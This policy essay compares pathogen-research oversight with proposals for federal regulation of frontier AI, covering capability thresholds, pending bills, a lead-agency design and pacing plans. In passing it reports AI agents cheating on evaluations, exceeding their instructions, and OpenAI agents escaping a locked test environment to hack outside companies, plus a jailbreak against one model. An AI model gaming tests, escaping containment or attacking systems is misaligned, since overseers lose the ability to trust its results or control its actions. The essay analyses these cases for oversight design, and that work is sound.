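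The long pathogen pauses are also a poor guide to how an AI pause would work, because AI companies have more to lose from waiting. Universities had little choice but to wait for federal money, and many of their scientists could work on something else. A company whose model could be out of date within months has strong reasons to sue, lobby or look for a way around the rules. Officials may therefore need to justify a pause on AI development more precisely and review it more often.

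AI also changes faster than most of these procedures allow for, which weakens the case for copying the procedures themselves. The 2026 pathogen policy gives its review body 90 days to assess an ordinary proposal, three times the longest period of early access in the June AI order. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2025 that biosafety rules tend to react to new threats and lag behind the science. The warning applies even more to AI, because a definition that takes years to fix could remain unclear for several generations of models.

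Pathogen and AI rules also identify danger differently. Pathogen policies have relied on lists of organisms, which miss unlisted viruses, or on descriptions of dangerous outcomes, which reviewers can interpret differently. For AI, companies and lawmakers have turned to thresholds based on what a model can do. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that major developers have adopted "if-then" commitments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In these commitments, a company decides in advance what precautions it will take if a model is found to have a certain dangerous ability.

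The same paper describes California's SB-53 as the first statute on frontier AI safety. It requires disclosure of safety practices, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes helping someone make one of these weapons. As a state law, it does not depend on federal funding or the White House accord. But disclosure can show what a company plans without giving officials the power to stop a release.

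*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends linking thresholds set in advance to proportionate measures. These could include closer monitoring, different levels of access for different users, restrictions on deployment, or limits on releasing the weights. Officials would then have options between doing nothing and taking a model offline.

Capability thresholds could reduce the problem of vague definitions, because testers can run a model and compare its score with a published limit. But they can do this only after the developer has trained the model, just as the bird flu teams had to make a virus before they could see whether it spread between ferrets. Some AI agents also cheat on evaluations, so a score can be misleading. Commerce and Anthropic had no agreed threshold in the Fable dispute, which shows why regulators need to set one in advance.

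Copying is the difference that most strengthens the case for early review. A laboratory can destroy a dangerous sample, and a developer can turn off a model on its own servers, but neither can recall information that other people have copied. Releasing a model's weights is therefore more like publishing a method for making a virus than keeping the virus in a freezer. An agency that first tests an open-weight model after its release has even fewer options than the NSABB had with the bird flu papers, because anyone could already have downloaded the complete model.

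The Select Agent Program is also a weaker template for AI because model weights can be copied. The program can register a few hundred institutions that hold listed organisms, but no agency could realistically register everyone who downloads a popular model. A licensing system would have to apply before the weights became public.

Finally, frontier developers have much of the expertise and most of the detailed information about their own models. NIH could ask scientists from many universities to look for hazards in a proposal. CAISSI is small and depends on developers for access, so it could end up having to take their claims on faith, as NSABB members had to do with an intelligence assessment in 2012. This strengthens the case for independent review but makes such review harder to achieve, because reviewers need both independence and enough technical knowledge to challenge the company.

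### Biosecurity and other models for AI governance

Researchers disagree about which field AI regulators should learn from. *Catching Bugs*, a study of the Select Agent Program by the think tank IAPS, made an early case for biosecurity. It argues that AI resembles research on dangerous pathogens in that governments lack expertise, the risks are uncertain and change quickly, and serious danger can arise during development as well as after release. The program could therefore serve as a precedent for licensing AI developers before they release a model.

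In the full paper, IAPS concludes that the program seems to have had a positive effect overall. Its main appeal as a model for AI is that registration and inspection apply regardless of who funds the work, a power federal AI agencies lack. But the program covered none of the private or self-funded pathogen work in the table. The precedent supports giving a regulator legal authority over AI developers, but it also shows that the regulator's reach depends heavily on how the rules define what needs a license.

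*AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that voluntary commitments are insufficient, even though two of its authors had signed a statement of such commitments as supporters. The statement's signatories promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The article points out that society does not rely on scientists' voluntary agreements alone to keep live Ebola virus safe or to protect people who take part in experiments.

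This comparison is a fair argument for binding rules, and it applies to the White House accord as well, but it doesn't settle which rules would work. A laboratory handling Ebola can follow containment methods that scientists have tested over decades, while developers and regulators are still working out how to measure and contain dangerous abilities in AI models.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* offers more recent support. It proposes that reviewers assess AI-enabled biological research before it begins and throughout the project, considering the model's abilities, the intended use, safer alternatives and the available safeguards. The paper also cites interviews with 130 people from universities, government, industry and policy organizations, of whom 76 percent called the misuse of AI in biology an urgent concern and 74 percent wanted clearer governance standards. The interviews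 show that people in the field want better rules, but they are weaker evidence that pathogen rules would suit AI risks outside biology.

*Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation* argues that biosecurity should no longer rely on fixed lists of known threats, which cannot cope with new pathogens that AI might help people design. It recommends learning from cybersecurity, which once concentrated on keeping attackers out of a protected network. Many organizations have since adopted "zero trust", which assumes an attacker may already be inside.

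The record supports the criticism of lists, since unlisted coronaviruses fell outside the DURC policies for more than a decade. Zero trust also makes sense for AI agents that may exceed their instructions and for weights that someone may steal. But it works best when damage is limited and repairable. A company can rebuild a hacked network, but nobody can reliably contain a pandemic virus once it is spreading widely. Cybersecurity therefore cannot replace review of the most dangerous work before it starts.

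*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* prefers nuclear energy as a model because inspectors can find large data centers, measure computing power and trace scarce chips. This comparison fits training better than the pathogen comparison does, because a data center is much harder to hide than a few vials. It fits less well after release, when people can copy the weights and run them elsewhere. Each copy is as useful as the original, whereas nuclear inspectors have a limited amount of material to track.

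These models can be combined. A regulator could count data centers the way nuclear inspectors count nuclear material, but it would still need the independence and legal authority that pathogen oversight often lacked.

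## Principles for coordinating federal AI oversight

Only Congress can give a federal regulator lasting authority over frontier developers. The pathogen cases suggest six principles for a law granting that authority. Each would have drawbacks, and several would be harder to apply to a software company than to a laboratory.

### Duties follow the activity, whoever pays

The 2017 framework applied only to proposals for HHS funding, so it did not cover privately funded projects like the horsepox vaccine. For AI, training or using a powerful model should trigger the duty to test and report, whether investors, customers or a federal grant paid for it.

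The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, takes this approach. It would apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations for use in interstate or foreign commerce. This would include anyone who takes steps to start a training run for such a system.

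Such a rule can burden companies that pose little danger. "Substantially modifies", for example, could include a small firm that adapts a large model for its own customers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, raised this problem when Anthropic's chief executive outlined AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford and startups can't. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models".

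Sacks is right that a fixed cost burdens a small firm more, and Amodei runs one of the few companies that could easily pay it. But Sacks's charge is stronger against a law that covers every custom model than against Amodei's proposal, which covers only frontier models. A high threshold may, however, miss dangerous models as training gets cheaper, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and customize.

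Officials therefore need to be able to move the threshold. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The DURC policies covered the same 15 agents and toxins for more than a decade, even though officials could have changed the list without a vote in Congress.

### The reviewer does not promote or fund the work

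NIAID decided which of its own projects HHS would review. Congress had faced a larger conflict of interest of this kind in nuclear power. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged a civilian nuclear industry and regulated its safety. Critics argued that the AEC went easy on an industry it was trying to build, and in 1974 Congress voted to abolish it. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. Research and development went to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

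After the split, the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, and the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's work. Later critics made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in nuclear power had little reason to approve a reactor. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

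The history of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) supports separating the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation, but it also shows that a new agency can keep its predecessor's practices. It is hard to say how much the split itself improved safety, because the industry's costs and the safety rules were changing in the same years.

CAISI has a milder version of the AEC's conflict of interest, since it tests American models and promotes American industry abroad. Congress could give the promotional work to another part of the Commerce Department. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would instead put testing in the Energy Department, which inherited the AEC's research and development work and now leads the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up research with AI.

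Assigning AI regulation and promotion to separate agencies would require the government to recruit scarce specialists for both. It could also make the regulator too cautious, because its officials would take the blame for an accident and get no credit for a useful product. Deadlines and appeals would address that caution better than having the regulator also promote the industry.

### Developers report at defined thresholds

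HHS could review only the projects NIAID referred to it, and NIAID referred four in more than six years. A law for AI could list the events that trigger a report and require developers to send the report directly to the reviewer. Amodei proposes a risk assessment every time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Under his proposal, companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and share key sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

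The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require less of developers. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights if the energy secretary requested them. But the bill contains no specific duty to report a bad result unprompted, so the secretary would have to know what to request.

A reporting duty also needs precise wording. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes an AI system that deviates from its operators' rules or works beyond the scope they intended. Ordinary chatbots often do this, so a duty based on that definition would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. A score on a published test, or an agent's escape from a test environment, would be easier to recognize.

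Companies could still avoid a threshold by not running the test for it. The law would have to require the tests as well as the reports, and someone other than the developer would have to repeat a sample of the tests. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside each company with "roughly employee-like access". They might notice a test that the company had quietly dropped, though people who spend years inside a company can start to see its problems the way its staff do.

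### One named official can stop work

No federal official had clear power to stop Boston University's experiments, and when the Commerce Department wanted two Anthropic models taken offline, it had to interpret an export rule broadly. A statute could authorize one official to temporarily halt a model's release, training or internal use, and set out how the company can appeal.

Senate negotiators were discussing part of this in September 2026. Their draft would let the government block certain model releases and let the company challenge the decision in federal court, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Amodei would extend the power to block to training and internal use, under "a well-defined administrative process".

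Nuclear regulation offers some support for giving this power to one person. The Three Mile Island investigators wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. The government kept the commissioners, but President Carter's 1980 reorganization plan gave their chairman the power to act in an emergency.

A deadline for the official's decision needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. The requirement would then depend on the agency having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. If developers had to keep waiting instead, a slow agency could block a product without making a decision, as tuberculosis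 researchers found after OSTP missed its own deadline by more than ten months. One compromise would be to let the official extend the deadline once, with written reasons that a court could review.

The best argument against a single official is that a president can pressure one person more easily than a commission. Conner has warned that officials could use control over releases to help allies. A court could reverse an unfair order, but by then the company might have lost weeks of sales.

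### Every pause states what evidence ends it

None of the three pathogen pauses made resuming work depend on showing that the risk had fallen. An order to stop work on an AI model should set the conditions for lifting it, such as the share of test attacks that a new safeguard must block and who will run those attacks. Working out these conditions first could delay the order in an emergency, so officials could issue a short order and add the conditions within a few days.

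Sometimes nobody will know how to produce the evidence, as with the flu experiments that the government paused in 2014. An expiry date would limit the damage from such an impossible standard, because the official would have to justify every renewal. Officials might also choose a test because it is convenient, and developers could then train a model to pass it. Keeping some of the test questions secret would make that harder.

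### Decisions and reasons are public, as far as security allows

HHS approved two H5N1 projects without telling the public, and GAO and ASPR still give conflicting accounts of the advice HHS gave on another project. An AI regulator should publish how many models it reviewed and why it cleared, delayed or blocked each one. It could withhold from the public the prompts that produced a dangerous answer, but show them privately to a congressional committee.

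The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would provide for classified testing. The company would receive a formal report and Congress would receive annual recommendations, but the bill does not require the department to tell the public anything about a particular model.

Developers could reasonably object that a public finding would reveal a weakness to criminals. The agency could wait to publish until the developer had fixed the flaw, although some flaws have no quick fix. Officials may also write blander reasons when they know a company's lawyers and competitors will read them.

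### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had not given any agency these powers over AI developers. In pathogen research, the closest attempt is the Risky Research Review Act, introduced in both chambers in March 2025. According to GAO, the bill would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life-science research. A funding agency would need this board's approval, whereas it can reject the advice of the review body in the July 2026 policy.

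The board would separate review from funding, but it would control only federal money. Another Senate bill would deny federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function experiments. That could discourage privately funded work at universities, but it would not deter a company that has no federal grants. The Congressional Research Service also lists a less drastic option, a federal policy that would align the agencies' rules and give research institutions one consistent review process.

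The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would apply to private developers. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program. A developer that refused to take part could not release its model outside the company and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. If a developer did take part, the department could recommend ways to contain a dangerous model, but the bill would not let it block the release because of a bad test result.

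The program is meant to help Congress decide on permanent rules. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a system of oversight, including any licensing requirements. It would also develop options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) points out that the bill provides no new funding and argues that compulsory disclosure, backed by fines, would in effect be regulation. The lack of money is the more serious problem, because the department could test frontier models well only by taking people and computers from other work.

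The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee in September 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* recorded no further action by June 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that his chamber would not act on AI before the November election.

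Other members of Congress prefer disclosure. The Frontier Act would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its main backers, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had earlier circulated a broader draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group said that draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A House bill unveiled the same week as the Frontier Act would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

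Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley also plans a bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful without requiring an official to approve each model. It works less well against the worst harms, because no company could pay for a pandemic. It also doesn't help the government learn about a danger before someone gets hurt.

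| Proposal | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Risky Research Review Act | Independent board approves federal funding for risky life-science research | Introduced in both chambers, March 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Compulsory testing by the Energy Department; no power to block a model over its results | Sponsors sought a vote, September 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty to design against catastrophic risks; power to block releases | No public text as of mid-September 2026 |
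| Frontier Act | Audits and transparency reports | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| House "kill switch" bill | Government can shut down or restrict risky models | Unveiled in July 2026 |
| Amodei's outline | Compulsory testing, power to block, embedded evaluators and limits on pace | Essay, November 2026; not a bill |

Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has already published a framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). But the president could veto any bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the new Congress as a chance to pass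 light-touch rules. A law that required reports but gave nobody the power to stop a model might be the easiest to pass, though it would leave the government dependent on doubtful export controls in an emergency.

### Plans to pace development

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. A week later, employees of the leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

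The letter did not require the signers to agree on when to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator thezvi argues that governments and companies must prepare early, or they will fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. The June order that took Anthropic's models offline supports this argument, since Commerce had neither an agreed standard nor a tool designed for the purpose. OpenAI also endorsed work on pacing tools. But the letter is only a request, and it leaves open who would decide that a slowdown is necessary.

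Amodei's more specific outline would require a developer to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. This is meant to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The outline would combine the domestic limits with strict controls on chip exports to China.

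Anthropic already waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research aimed at improving future models. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. These steps show that a company can accept some delay, but its competitors may not. Amodei writes that "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk.

An inspector could easily check a fixed waiting period, but the period would end on schedule even if researchers had learned nothing or had found a new danger. According to VandeHei and Allen, OpenAI's leaders have proposed that developers prove their safeguards work before crossing the next capability threshold. This evidence-based limit comes closer to the principle for ending a pause, but it would need thresholds that outsiders can measure.

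Slowing down can also give society time to prepare. After the July breach, Altman said it might be necessary to pace AI development so that society could "harden" around the new capabilities, Axios reported. Backup systems for hospitals, faster software repairs and better disease surveillance would make society more resilient, and may deserve as much attention as the timing of a model's release. These defenses also help against models that American reviewers cannot reliably stop, such as those from foreign developers or companies that hide their test results. But they take years to build, and they are weakest against harms that spread faster than people can respond, such as a pandemic. They should therefore supplement review rather than replace it.

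### A single agency, a lead agency or a White House council

A single agency would be clearly responsible for every dangerous model. It could build up permanent staff, keep all the incident reports in one place and ask Congress for new powers when it found a gap. But it would take years to recruit experts in cyberattacks, biology and nuclear weapons, and companies would have good reason to concentrate their lobbying on it.

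Dispersed oversight has advantages over a new agency. The NSA, CDC and Energy Department each know things about AI's possible harms, some of them classified, that a new agency would struggle to learn. Moving their specialists into a new agency would separate them from the colleagues and daily work that keep their knowledge current.

Separate overseers can also catch each other's mistakes. In Reedley, the FBI closed its investigation and CDC declined to test the samples, but a city code enforcement officer and her local colleagues kept investigating. American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to Fable's withdrawal. If a single agency oversaw everything and reached a wrong conclusion, nobody else might have the authority or information to challenge it.

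Dividing oversight among several agencies also makes it harder to capture. A company might win over Commerce and still have to answer to the FTC, a state regulator or a court. The division also protects companies from a president who wants to punish one of them, because no single official controls everything they need. State laws are part of this protection. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and test results, and argues that a federal law should override state rules only on the specific safety functions it covers.

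But redundancy helps only if at least two overseers examine the same risk. Pathogen rules overlapped on some projects and missed others. Agencies can also assume that someone else is handling a problem, and a company can exploit their disagreements. The case for dispersed oversight therefore supports keeping several sources of expertise and authority, but not leaving gaps that nobody is responsible for.

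A White House council, such as the Super Intelligence Force, can act quickly and settle disputes among departments. But it has no statutory authority over a developer, and its priorities can change with the president's. It is better suited to coordinating agencies than to reviewing individual models.

A lead agency with binding coordination would keep most of the advantages of both arrangements. It would receive every required report and have the power to stop work. The law would require it to consult the specialist agencies, which would have to reply by a deadline, and to explain any decision to reject their advice. The FTC, prosecutors and the states would keep their own powers. The Select Agent Program is a modest precedent, since the law already makes HHS and the Agriculture Department share responsibility for pathogens that threaten both people and animals.

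CAISI could become the lead agency, but only with a statute, a much larger budget and no duty to promote the industry. The agency might not need to be enormous, because the Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier developers and argues that a government-run assessment at that scale could be faster than building a market of private assessors. Private testers could still repeat some of the government's tests as a second opinion.

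A lead agency could become the only overseer in practice if other agencies stopped maintaining their own expertise or always deferred to it. To prevent this, Congress would need to fund specialists outside the lead agency and let them tell Congress when they disagreed with the lead agency's decisions.

### From a test result to a decision

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, and its testers find that the model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through changes that might make a flu virus more transmissible. The developer's staff are already using the model.

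The table shows what would happen to that result under the present arrangements and under a lead agency. The deadlines in the last column are illustrative, except for the 24-hour limit, which comes from the July 2026 pathogen policy.

| Stage | Present arrangements | Lead agency with statutory authority |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Testers and managers know; the company decides whom to tell | Testers and managers know; the result has crossed a published limit |
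| Within 24 hours | No general federal duty to report the result | Company reports to the lead agency, which alerts CDC and the Energy Department |
| Within two weeks | CAISSI learns of it if the company shares the result or submits the model for testing | Government testers repeat the test; the specialist agencies must give their views |
| Before release | Company can delay or go ahead; Commerce could try an export control if it knew | Named official clears the model, sets conditions or orders a temporary hold |
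| Internal use | Company decides | Official can restrict who uses the model and for what |
| Challenge | Company can negotiate or bring a difficult lawsuit against an export control | Company can appeal quickly, then go to court |
| End of a hold | Whatever Commerce and the company agree | Outside testers confirm that the safeguards meet the stated standard, or the order expires |
| Publication | Company decides, subject to state disclosure laws | Agency publishes its decision and reasons, without the dangerous instructions |

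The danger in this example also currently falls outside the government's main programs. The June order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous only in biology might not qualify. The October guidance on incidents concerns agents that take actions nobody requested, but this model answered the question its testers asked. California's SB-53 requires reports of certain serious incidents, but a bad test result that harmed nobody probably would not count.

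The outside auditor that the company promised to hire by December 31 might see the result and tell the board. The board could then delay the release, but the White House accord sets no penalty if the board does nothing. An employee might also warn an official, but the government would then be depending on one person's courage. Otherwise, officials might first hear of the danger when someone outside the company found the same ability after release.

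A lead agency would learn about it within a day if the company ran the right test and reported honestly. The agency would still face a difficult judgment, because the testers might have overestimated how much the model helped. An expert can recognize a correct answer that a novice couldn't use. The agency would need biologists to compare people working with the model against people using a search engine and textbooks. If the difference was small, the official should let the release go ahead, and the company would have lost perhaps two weeks.

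If the difference was large, the hold might require the company to add a filter and show that outside testers could not get the instructions within a set number of attempts. If a competitor released a similar model in the meantime, the agency would have to test it against the same limit. If the company planned to release the model's weights publicly, a filter would offer little protection, because users could remove it. The official might then have to block that release while allowing customers to use the model on the company's servers.

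A careful company could do most of this without a regulator, perhaps faster. It could postpone the release, ask CAISSI for help and fix the safeguards before anyone outside knew about the problem. The statute would matter most if the company's managers doubted their own testers, or if a rival was about to release its model first.
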